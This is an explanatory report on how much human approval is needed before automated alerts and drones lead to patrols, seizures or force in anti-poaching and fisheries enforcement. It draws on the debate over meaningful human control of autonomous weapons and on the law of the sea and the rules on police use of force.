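# Human approval of autonomous drones and other automated actions in environmental enforcement

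## What can an automated alert set in motion in environmental enforcement?

Rangers, coastguards, navies and environmental agencies enforce the laws that protect wildlife, fish stocks, forests and land, usually with too few staff to watch all the ground or water they cover. Over the past decade, many of them have added cameras, animal collars, satellites, drones and fences with built-in sensors. Much of this equipment feeds software that sends an automatic alert when a sensor or model detects a possible offence. An alert does not establish that an offence took place, since a warthog pushing under a fence can trigger one as easily as a poacher climbing it.

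Staff may just log an automated alert, or they may respond by launching a drone, sending an armed patrol, seizing a boat or barring a farmer from using a field. Interdiction means physically stopping, turning back, seizing or disabling a person, vessel, machine or animal. Someone has to decide whether an alert justifies interdiction, often quickly and on evidence from a machine. As software does more of the detection and drones do more of their own flying, agencies have to settle which of these decisions a person must still make.

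### From sensor to review

An enforcement action that involves an automated alert has six steps: sensing, alert, verification, decision, action and review. A device detects something, and software compares the signal with a rule or a trained model and sends an alert. The alert is checked against other evidence, then someone chooses a response, and staff or a machine carry it out. Someone later reviews whether the response was right.

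Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, a 96,000-hectare rhino reserve in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal, has most of these links working. Its "smart fence" detects any intrusion or tampering and automatically alerts the control centre of Ezemvelo KZN Wildlife, the provincial conservation agency, according to the Sunday Times (2025). *Sparks of hope in the sad rhino graveyards of KwaZulu-Natal* (Carnie, 2026) describes more than 200 cameras inside the park that are triggered by movement. Their images go to a service provider in California, which analyses them and emails the results to the park's operations room within minutes. Carnie does not say how much of this analysis is automated.

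If an image looks suspicious, a pilot launches a drone, sometimes from the roof of a pickup truck, and uses its thermal and laser cameras to find out more. If the drone or other footage confirms an incursion, armed "stopper groups" set out on foot, by vehicle or by helicopter, some with tracking dogs. Staff at the control centre track all their own people through digital tags so that they do not shoot one another in the dark.

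The park therefore has two verification steps, each of which an alert must pass before the next, more intrusive action. The image analysis uses a picture that is already some minutes old, while the drone supplies a live one. Putting the drone second also makes the operator's job easier. Mongabay calculated in 2015 that with a drone flying at 22 metres per second and a camera covering a strip 500 metres wide, an operator has to scan more than a hectare of land every second, often on a phone or tablet. Cameras and automatic recognition have improved since then, but a drone sent to a specific place is still much easier to use well than one on a general search.

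Coordination between people can fail even when the equipment works. In *Drones, AI, and the Missing Operational Readiness Link in African Wildlife Conservation*, Karanja reports on a March 2026 forum of conservation and drone specialists in Kenya. Karanja argues that an alert is wasted if a team does not know who receives it, who validates it, who launches and what follows. One panellist at the forum valued live drone video because it lets the command centre choose between sending rangers and responding in some other way.

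The park has published less about review than about any other step. Rangers sometimes have to appear in court after incidents with poachers, according to Ezemvelo KZN Wildlife's *Ezemvelo CEO Commends HiP Field Staff for Significant Reduction in Rhino Poaching* (2025), so the most serious outcomes do receive some outside scrutiny. Carnie does not say how many alerts came to nothing, and without that number nobody outside the park can judge how well the earlier checks work.

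### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a drone sits in a weatherproof box beside a smart fence, and the fence raises an alert at two in the morning.

With a human in the loop, the drone cannot take off until a person approves the flight. With a human on the loop, it takes off by itself while a person watches and can call it back. With the human out of the loop, it takes off, films the spot and returns, and nobody can stop it. The difference between "in" and "on" is clearest when the operator is asleep or busy with another alert, because a drone that needs approval then stays in its box, while one that is only supervised still takes off.

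These labels apply to individual actions, so one machine can carry several of them at once. The same drone might launch by itself, need a person's approval to switch on a loudspeaker, and archive its footage with no human involvement. Calling a whole system "autonomous" or "human-controlled" is therefore not very informative. At Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, a person is in the loop for the launch, and the pilot then directs the flight and adjusts the cameras.

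### A ladder of actions

How much human control an action needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The table lists the main responses to an alert, ordered roughly by harm and reversibility.

| Action | Cost if the alert was false | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Some loss of privacy | Yes, by deleting the record |
| Send a drone to look | Disturbance to people and animals, pilot's time | Yes, apart from the disturbance |
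| Warn by light or loudspeaker | Fright, possible panic | Mostly |
| Send a patrol | Staff drawn away from elsewhere, risk of an armed encounter | Yes, until the patrol meets someone |
| Block the use of land or a licence | Lost income | Yes, but not a missed season |
| Seize or destroy equipment | Lost livelihood | Seizure yes, destruction no |
| Use force | Injury or death | No |

The order is debatable in places. Blocking the use of land injures nobody physically, but it can affect a person whom no officer has met. Brazil's remote embargo, for instance, bars the use of illegally cleared land based on satellite evidence, without a site visit.

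Sending a patrol is even harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. A controller can call the rangers back, but they are armed and heading out at night towards people who may be armed too. In July 2017 field rangers at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi killed two poachers, and police arrested three more who had escaped (BusinessLIVE, 2017). *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of reserves around Kruger National Park, warns that catching armed poachers in the field carries a high risk that rangers or poachers will die. Rangers on the spot decide whether to shoot, and the control room will rarely have time to take part. Whoever approves the patrol therefore accepts some chance of a death, which is a good reason to finish verifying the alert before the patrol leaves.

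### Systems in use on land

Many parks receive their alerts through EarthRanger, a software platform dating from 2015 that combines data from GPS collars, camera traps, patrol reports and remote sensors on one map (Fortune, 2026). According to Karanja, it is used in more than 130 protected areas in 34 countries. EarthRanger's glossary defines alerts as automated notifications sent by text message, email or WhatsApp when an event meets conditions that someone has specified. The software only sends the message, and people carry out the response. Ai2, the research institute that develops the platform, gives the example of a collared elephant that leaves its protected area or approaches a settlement. The alert mobilises a field team, which deals with the elephant. Some projects divide such collar alerts into tiers.

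EarthRanger can also pass on alerts from other software. Conservation International (2024) reports that, since September 2023, EarthRanger has received alerts at Conkouati-Douli National Park in the Republic of Congo from Skylight, an online vessel-monitoring service that uses AI. When a suspect fishing vessel enters the marine part of the park, the park sends out rangers on foot and by boat, who report what action is needed. Tracking data can establish that a vessel crossed a boundary, but proving that it fished there illegally usually takes more evidence, which rangers can help gather.

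In those cases the machine's role ends before anyone acts on the animal or the boat. Kazi ya Tembo, a Tanzanian organisation whose name means "working with elephants", uses the drone itself to drive animals away. Its pilots find crop-raiding elephants at night with thermal cameras and herd them off farmland with the high-pitched noise of the propellers. Daily Maverick reports that over about a year the teams made more than 2,000 flights, answered over 1,300 emergency call-outs and moved elephants away from farms in over 1,600 interventions. In one operation they and their partners moved more than 150 elephants nearly 70 kilometres over five days and nights, pausing to let the calves rest.

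This is a mild form of interdiction by drone. It uses noise, and a person flies the aircraft throughout. Carel Verhoef, who runs the project, says the method works on roughly 97 per cent of elephants. For stubborn animals, the pilots add a second drone or change the pitch of the propellers. In rare cases they fit flashing lights or have rangers on the ground fire pepper spray nearby. This sequence is sensible because a person watching the animal sees a milder measure fail before the team tries a harsher one.

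### Systems in use at sea

Illegal fishing poses the same problem over a larger area. The Blue Belt Programme is a British government scheme that helps protect the waters of the UK's Overseas Territories. Its bulletin *A global network of marine protected areas* reports 103.27 million square kilometres of satellite imagery in a single year. The programme's staff say that satellites, drones and data analytics have let enforcement officers spot illegal fishing and respond quickly. The imagery itself is on the lowest rung of the ladder because it only records.

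Uncrewed boats can stay closer to a suspect. The Australian-designed Bluebottle runs on solar, wind and wave energy and can remain at sea for long periods. *Navy trio work alongside Fiji in piloting uncrewed vessels* (New Zealand Defence Force, 2025) describes three navy specialists joining Fijian personnel at a centre in Suva to pilot two Bluebottles through Fiji's waters. According to the New Zealand Defence Force, the Bluebottles help to identify and track vessels that behave suspiciously, a crewed aircraft provides identification and oversight, and a Fijian Navy ship stands by for boarding and seizure. It also reports that military and customs controllers monitored the same two boats during a four-week deployment.

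Australia is buying such boats in larger numbers. The Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government invests $176 million in new fleet of Australian-made uncrewed vessels* (2026) announces 40 more Bluebottles, which will bring the naval fleet to 55. It mentions surveillance and national security but not fishing. The link to fisheries comes from a company statement reported in Taylor's *Uncrewed surface vessels to bolster Australia’s maritime border security* (2025). According to that statement, Australia's Maritime Border Command will use Bluebottles to detect illegal fishing, among other tasks, though this is so far only evidence of a plan.

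Australian practice is better documented for more serious measures, such as apprehending a vessel. On 29 January 2026, officers boarded an Indonesian vessel off the Northern Territory after the Yirralka Rangers, an Indigenous ranger group, reported suspicious activity. The officers found evidence of illegal fishing and consulted the national fisheries authority before apprehending the vessel, according to the Australian Border Force's *ABF to destroy foreign fishing vessel apprehended in NT waters* (2026). In May, a naval patrol detected two more boats. The Australian Border Force's *Authorities act on illegal fishing off Northern Territory* (2026) again describes a boarding that confirmed the suspicion before officers took further action.

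People supplied the tip in January and a crewed ship made the detection in May, so neither case shows how Australia would treat an alert from software. The same sequence would suit such an alert, because boarding the vessel tests the suspicion regardless of its source. The sequence is weaker after seizure, because an agency can return a seized boat if the investigation clears the crew, but not if it has already destroyed the boat. In the January case, the Border Force announced the vessel's destruction the day after the boarding, when the crew still faced investigation for "suspected offences". MarineLink reported in March that the force had intercepted 19 foreign fishing vessels off northern Queensland and in the Torres Strait since the start of the year and had destroyed nine.

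In all of these systems, people make the decisions. Pilots fly the drones, controllers supervise the uncrewed boats, and rangers or officers carry out the boardings, arrests and any use of force. These are only a handful of systems, though, and other agencies may work differently. Robots that kill pest animals raise separate questions.

### Whether the alerts reduce poaching

The drop in rhino poaching at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi looks impressive, and it is part of the case for acting quickly on alerts. The park lost 198 rhinos to poachers in 2024 and 63 in 2025, according to the South African Government's *Minister Willie Aucamp on 16% decline in rhino poaching*. It lost none in January 2026.

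Cameras, sensors and drones were only part of what changed. In 2024 Ezemvelo began dehorning the park's rhinos on a large scale, which leaves poachers little to take. It also revamped its anti-poaching units, gave staff polygraph tests to uncover collusion with poachers, and shared intelligence with private rhino owners. Ezemvelo KZN Wildlife's own *Ezemvelo Welcomes National Rhino Poaching Figures Decline, Highlights KZN’s Model of Success* (2026) says that no single intervention achieved the fall in poaching.

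The timing suggests that dehorning caused the initial drop. Daily Maverick's *Poaching at flagship KZN rhino reserve drops dramatically after emergency dehorning drive* (2024) reports that losses fell from 26 rhinos a month in 2023 to single figures by September 2024. The 63 deaths in 2025 average about five a month, so much of the improvement came within months of the first dehorning. Cedric Coetzee, Ezemvelo's adviser on rhino protection, told The Citizen (2026) that the drones, the dog unit and a helicopter with night vision came after that. They may well have helped keep the numbers down, but nobody ran a comparison, and some poachers may have gone elsewhere. In Kruger National Park, the toll rose from 88 to 175 in 2025.

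Kuiper and colleagues offer firmer evidence from 11 reserves in the Greater Kruger area between 2017 and 2023. Seven of the reserves dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two, at three different times, so the researchers could look for a sudden change in poaching at each date. They estimated that dehorning reduced poaching by 78 per cent, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 38 to 92. They found no statistical evidence that the ten other measures in their model, including detection cameras, rangers and tracking dogs, affected poaching. Dehorning took about 1.2 per cent of the roughly 74 million US dollars the reserves spent on protecting rhinos.

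The researchers caution that the other measures may still have helped, because reserves introduced them unevenly and often together, and the data may have been too sparse to reveal a real benefit. Cameras with AI detected numerous poachers, and dogs and aircraft helped rangers track and arrest several hundred. The alerts often led to arrests, but the researchers found no matching fall in rhino deaths. They suggest some reasons: corrupt staff leaked the positions of cameras and patrols, poverty drove new recruits to poaching, and courts often released arrested poachers on bail.

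## What makes human control meaningful?

In the systems described so far, a person approves, steers or carries out every serious action. But that person may not control the outcome, because an approver may have too little time or information to do more than accept the machine's recommendation. Diplomats and philosophers who work on autonomous weapons have argued over this problem for more than a decade. They call the kind of control they want "meaningful human control", a term that has since spread to other fields.

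### From a campaign phrase to the UN talks

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons, proposed the principle that humans should keep control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports that the principle won wide support among scholars and policy-makers. One attraction was the word "meaningful", which stresses the quality of the control, while "in the loop" describes only a person's place in the process. The paper adds that nobody had a detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant, so engineers and lawyers could not derive rules from it.

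Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without using the word "meaningful", and lists measures to secure it. States should limit the types of target, and the duration, area and number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. A human should assess the legal obligations, and the system should not be able to change its mission significantly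 without human intervention. Operators should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable itself. Other measures cover training, understandable screens and automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). There is less agreement on what that control consists of. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Both statements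 are in an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon, but arms-producing states including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and decisions under the convention need every member's agreement, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)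 regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

These talks concern weapons in armed conflict, so their outcome will not directly govern a park or a fisheries agency, but the reasoning behind the ICRC's proposals is still useful to both. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where. Limits on target, place and duration reduce that uncertainty before launch.

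The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes stricter limits on targets than the experts' text does. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may carry soldiers for a day but be back in civilian use when a weapon strikes it, and a sensor that recognises buses will not detect the change. Environmental enforcement has this difficulty in nearly every case, since a person beside a fence at night could be a poacher, a ranger or a herder looking for a lost cow.

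In the working paper, the ICRC also fears that security forces would adopt anti-personnel autonomous weapons for police work once armies had developed them. It believes such use would probably break human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a theory of control in the philosophy of free will, starting from the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. These two philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it can respond to good reasons and is truly their own. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces may know that he ought to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to leave the house, so his decision does not respond to his own reasons. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's.

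Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both ideas to people who act through machines. They call the extended ideas tracking and tracing, and treat each as necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. For example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

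A thermal detector at a reserve could fail in the same way. If its training images of poachers all show upright figures near a fence after dark, it may flag every figure that fits that description. It would then catch real poachers, and the agency might be pleased with it, but it would flag a ranger just as readily. The alert would not depend on whether the person is hunting illegally, which is the agency's reason for stopping someone.

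According to the paper, a system that works with probabilities can satisfy the tracking condition without being perfect, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for its purpose. The paper also suggests changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, a reserve could keep its own patrols out of a strip along the fence at night, so that the detector encounters fewer people it is bound to misjudge.

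Tracing concerns the people who design or use the system. At least one of them must understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. In a military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its users will answer for it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine because they have had too little training. As a result, nobody has both kinds of understanding. A software company and the staff of a park's control room could easily end up in the same position.

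People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but still be responsible for it because he chose to drink. On this view, pilots should find out before a flight whether the cockpit's automation will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make it possible to find out.

The theory does not settle whose reasons count, so a park authority and the villagers next door could disagree about whether a system tracks the right ones. It also allows for people to have meaningful control and use it to do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why a court could convict her.

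Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American security scholars, gave a more practical account in 2015. They argued that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the action is lawful. The weapon also needs proper design and testing, and the operators need training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote their description of failure, in which a person is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

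### Six conditions an agency can test

An agency can draw six conditions from these accounts, although they were not written for control rooms. An approver needs information, time, authority, competence, and the ability to refuse an action and to stop it once it has begun. Both philosophical accounts include information and competence. Time is necessary for a conscious decision. The "responsible chain of command" in the UN draft implies authority, and the draft's rule on deactivation covers stopping. All of the accounts imply the ability to refuse, because a person who can only approve is not making a decision.

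| Condition | A test an agency could run |
|---|---|
| Information | Show the approver old alerts with known outcomes on the usual screen, and count how many she judges correctly |
| Time | Let trained staff judge the same alerts without a clock, and compare the time they take with the time the procedure allows |
| Authority | Find real refusals in the log, and check whether a superior overruled or penalised the person |
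| Competence | Ask the approver when the sensor tends to be wrong and what the drone will do after approval |
| Ability to refuse | Run one drill in which the approver says no and another in which nobody answers, and see what the drone does |
| Ability to stop | Order a recall in mid-flight, and measure how far the drone travels before it turns back |

Most of these tests involve watching people and machines at work, because a written procedure can include powers that nobody can use in practice. Strength in one condition also does little to make up for weakness in another. For example, even an experienced officer has to guess without information, and a well-informed officer cannot intervene if the recall command arrives too late.

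### Twenty seconds and one thermal image

In a hypothetical case, a duty officer is alone in a reserve's control room at night when an alert appears with one thermal image. She has 20 seconds to approve an intercept, in which a drone will fly low at the suspect to drive him back over the fence.

The image shows a pale upright shape on darker ground. It may not show whether the person is carrying a rifle or a stick, and it cannot show what he intends. He might be a colleague. Staff tags like those at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi could rule that out, but this officer has only the image, so the information condition is not met.

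The time condition also fails. Twenty seconds is long enough to look at a picture but too short to radio the nearest patrol or open another map. Fixing only one of the two failures would help little, because a reviewer needs both other information to consult and time to read it.

The officer seems to have the authority to decide, since the roster assigns her the decision. How freely she could use it depends on how her superiors treated the last officer who let a real poacher go. Her competence depends on her training, especially on whether she knows how often such alerts are false.

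Her ability to refuse depends on what the software does when the 20 seconds run out. If the drone stays in its box, she can refuse by doing nothing, but if it launches, failing to answer in time counts as consent. She can stop the flight only if the radio link works and she is still watching the drone rather than handling another alert.

Two of the conditions therefore fail on the facts alone. She can authorise the flight but has no basis for judging whether it is justified, so her approval is almost useless as a check on the intercept.

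The result would be different if the same image and the same 20 seconds led only to an observation flight at a good height. A mistake would then waste some battery life and cause a disturbance, and she knows enough to accept that risk. The flight would also bring back live video, which she lacked for the more serious decision. Whether control is meaningful depends on the action being approved, so an approver may be well equipped to send a camera but not to send the same aircraft at a person.

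### Who answers for the mistake

Suppose the officer approves the intercept and the drone strikes a villager taking a short cut home, who loses an eye. The programmers never foresaw this use of their detector, the agency bought the equipment in good faith, and the officer had 20 seconds to decide. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

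Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a reason to doubt that recording an approver's name in the log closes the gap. Some kinds of legal liability require only that a person or organisation caused the harm in a fairly simple sense, so the villager might well obtain compensation. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If the officer lacked these, blaming her would be unfair, and the charge might also fail in court. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots similarly told the UN experts that meaningful accountability for weapons is possible only where there is meaningful human control.

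Human operators tend to take the blame for accidents over which they had little control. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where much of the blame fell on the operators closest to the failure.

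In most versions of this case, whoever set the time limit and decided that one image was enough is more responsible than the officer. That person had weeks to think about it and could have asked for advice. The agency could reasonably reply that the officer accepted the post and knew its terms. If she had seen for months that the screen showed her too little, and could have complained but didn't, her silence makes her partly responsible, as a pilot who skips his checks is. But an inquiry that examines only the officer named in the log will usually miss the larger share of responsibility.

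An approver can close the responsibility gap if she had real control when she approved the action. Otherwise, her signature makes the gap harder to see, and the agency may be worse off than if it had admitted that nobody was able to judge.

### Should control move to the planning stage?

Some critics conclude that human control should not depend on approving individual actions. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues this in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article on the Lieber Institute's blog about the law of war. He says that approval requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming cuts the link, so the human's part often ends when the drone locks on to a target hundreds of metres away. Where the link survives, targets arrive faster than operators can review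 them. Carey argues that an operator who approves them in seconds is often just making the machine's judgment look like a human decision.

He would hold commanders responsible for two decisions that they can make slowly and on the record. One is the choice of program, meaning the target classes, rules and degree of autonomy that a machine receives before it sets out. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already work this way, selecting among prepared doctrines instead of approving every interception.

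For the other decision, commanders would divide the map into cells and give each one a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. They would set a lower limit for a cell that contained a hospital. The drone would store the boundaries on board so it could obey them without a radio link, and it would switch to its most restrictive mode at the expiry time. After an accident, investigators could ask who had classified the cell and whether the classification was right.

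Much of this would suit a nature reserve. Managers know where the footpaths, tourist camps and patrol routes are. They could decide in daylight, after talking to the villages concerned, to prohibit low flights near people in those places. Such a rule is likely to protect more people than an officer's glance at a thermal image.

Carey's argument against individual approval is weaker outside a war. He accepts that "permissive environments" still allow deliberate approval, and few poachers can jam a radio link as an army can. His scheme also gives machines full authority only in cells that contain no civilians and no friendly forces. Actions against people in a reserve would not meet that condition, because practically everyone a drone could encounter there is a ranger or a civilian, and poachers are civilians.

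The experts in Geneva faced the same choice between planning and approval. Their chair asked whether people may exercise judgement indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Some scholars say a human must always decide close to the moment of each attack. Others think proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, are enough.

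Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from a distance and well in advance. But they doubt that existing procedures would be sufficient, because a commander would have to judge how well the software resists tampering, whether the machine can comply with the law in that particular place, how well its operators are trained and several other matters. Officially requiring the commander to understand all this does not ensure that they do.

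The UN drafts include limits on area and duration, which apply during planning, and deactivation, which applies during the operation. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered during the September session, urged states to keep both kinds of measure.

The best argument for keeping both advance planning and human approval is that they catch different mistakes. Planners can rule out every flight over a village, but they cannot know who will be at the fence on a given night. The officer who approves the action may be able to see that the figure at the fence is a child, a case the plan did not foresee, but she cannot repair a badly trained detector during a shift.

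Carey's criticism still applies to any approval that resembles the duty officer's. An agency that relies on such approvals can give its approvers more time and better evidence. If it cannot, it should limit the drone to actions for which a quick approval is good enough, such as watching from a distance.

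## What does the law require before an alert leads to force, seizure or a sanction?

Judges ask whether an officer had the power to act, what she had reason to believe and whether a milder measure would have worked. They seldom ask whether she was in the loop or on it. The answers depend on the action. A state that may film a fishing boat may have no right to board it, and grounds for boarding do not justify opening fire. An alert can supply some of the facts the law requires, but rarely all of them.

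### Force against people

A ranger in a nature reserve in peacetime is doing police work, so she is subject to human rights law rather than the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes that human rights law would also cover police use of autonomous weapons.

The most detailed international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990). It covers every officer with police powers, especially powers of arrest or detention, including many park rangers and any soldiers who exercise those powers. Lawyers widely regard many of the principles' key norms as binding, even though the principles are not a treaty, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

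The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials require officers to try non-violent means first. Officers may use force "only if other means remain ineffective" or offer no promise of success, and they must act "in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate objective". Principle 9 sets a stricter rule for firearms. An officer may use one against a person only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger or prevent their escape. Even then, intentional lethal use may "only be made when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

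Principle 9 makes no exception for wildlife or property. A ranger who sees a man running for the fence with a rhino horn may chase and arrest him, but she may not shoot him to recover the horn or because he is about to get away. A gang that is shooting or about to shoot is a grave threat to life. Since poachers sometimes fire on patrols, one could argue that armed poaching is itself such a threat, but this is much less convincing when a camera has recorded a man carrying a rifle two kilometres from the nearest ranger.

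Courts have applied the same rule to fugitives. In *Nachova v Bulgaria* (2005), military police had shot dead two unarmed conscripts who had escaped from custody. The European Court of Human Rights held that police may not shoot at a fugitive who threatens nobody and is not suspected of a violent offence, even if he escapes as a result. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar decision in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis policeman had shot a 15-year-old burglary suspect who was climbing a fence, although the policeman was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. The court held that before police use deadly force against a fleeing suspect, they must have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

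A fence sensor or thermal camera detects that somebody is there, which is evidence of trespass and perhaps of poaching. It gives almost no information about whether anyone's life is in danger. The alert alone therefore cannot justify gunfire, however accurate the detector is. Any justification has to come from what the rangers find when they meet the suspect.

What the control room tells officers to expect can affect how they interpret what they find. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but found by ten votes to nine that the killings breached the right to life, in part because the soldiers' superiors had presented working hypotheses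 to them as certainties. A controller makes the same mistake by radioing "armed poacher at the north gate" when the software has reported a probable human shape.

Drones may help officers obey these rules. Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and warn clearly before using firearms, with enough time for the suspect to respond, unless a warning would be dangerous or pointless. A drone's loudspeaker can deliver this warning while the patrol is still at a safe distance. The message must be in a language the suspect understands and must identify the officers, since the sound of a drone alone does not.

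A drone that carries tear gas or flies low at a man to drive him back is a harder case. The United Nations principles encourage non-lethal weapons as an alternative to guns, but require that their use be carefully evaluated and controlled. Christof Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, suggested that the UN Human Rights Council set out the legal framework for armed drones. Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014) reports that later in 2014 he warned that police may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to check whether the force is excessive. He also asked who is responsible when officers use force remotely and something goes wrong.

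The requirement to try non-violent means first is probably decisive for the duty officer with 20 seconds and one thermal image. A low pass at a person on rough ground at night can injure him, so she would have to explain why a spoken warning or an observation flight had no promise of working. She could hardly do so when nobody had tried either.

### Boarding and arrest at sea

At sea, an agency's powers depend on where the suspect vessel is. In the exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state controls fishing. Article 73 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets it board, inspect and arrest vessels and bring court proceedings "as may be necessary to ensure compliance" with its fishing laws (text from InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties).

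The IMCS Network's *Article 73 Handbook*, a guide to maritime enforcement, describes the responsibilities that limit these powers. The state must promptly release an arrested vessel and its crew once someone posts a reasonable bond. It may not imprison people for fisheries offences in the zone unless the states concerned have agreed to allow it. It must also promptly notify the flag state, the country where the vessel is registered.

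Article 73 does not set a standard of proof for inspections, so a coastal state can send officers to board a vessel because of a satellite alert if boarding is necessary to check compliance. Destroying the vessel is harder to reconcile with the article's duty to release it on bond. The Australian Border Force announced the destruction of one boat a day after boarding it. The duty applied to that boat only if officers caught it beyond the territorial sea, since Article 73 does not cover the territorial sea closer to shore.

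Part VII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, *High Seas*, sets the rules for waters beyond any state's zone. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign vessel only with "reasonable ground for suspecting" piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting, a lack of nationality, or that the vessel is concealing that it has the same nationality as the warship. Illegal fishing is not on the list, so even an accurate alert about illegal nets does not allow a foreign warship to board without the flag state's consent or a treaty that permits it.

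Article 110 also allows officers to examine a ship further only if suspicion remains after they have checked its documents. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss.

The convention has no express rule on force during an arrest, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) set one out in *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999). In October 1997, Guinean patrol boats had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been selling fuel to fishing vessels off West Africa. The tribunal held that states must avoid force as far as possible and that any force "must not go beyond what is reasonable and necessary in the circumstances".

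According to the tribunal, officers normally begin by signalling the ship to stop. If that fails, they may take other steps, such as firing across its bows. They may use force against the ship only as a last resort, after a further warning and with every effort not to endanger life. The tribunal found that the Guineans had used excessive force against the *Saiga*. The ship was low in the water and had a top speed of about ten knots, so they could have boarded it without much difficulty. Instead they fired live ammunition at it, and after boarding unopposed they fired on deck and into the engine. Two people suffered serious injuries.

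### Can a drone order a ship to stop?

A fishing boat that spots a patrol will often flee to the high seas. Article 111 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the coastal state follow and arrest it there, a power called hot pursuit. The *Saiga* judges described the conditions for this power as cumulative, so the pursuit is unlawful if any one of them is not met. The drafters had crewed ships and aircraft in mind. Bouzidi, a law professor in Algeria, argues that technology has since changed practice so much that it is hard to set specific conditions for hot pursuit.

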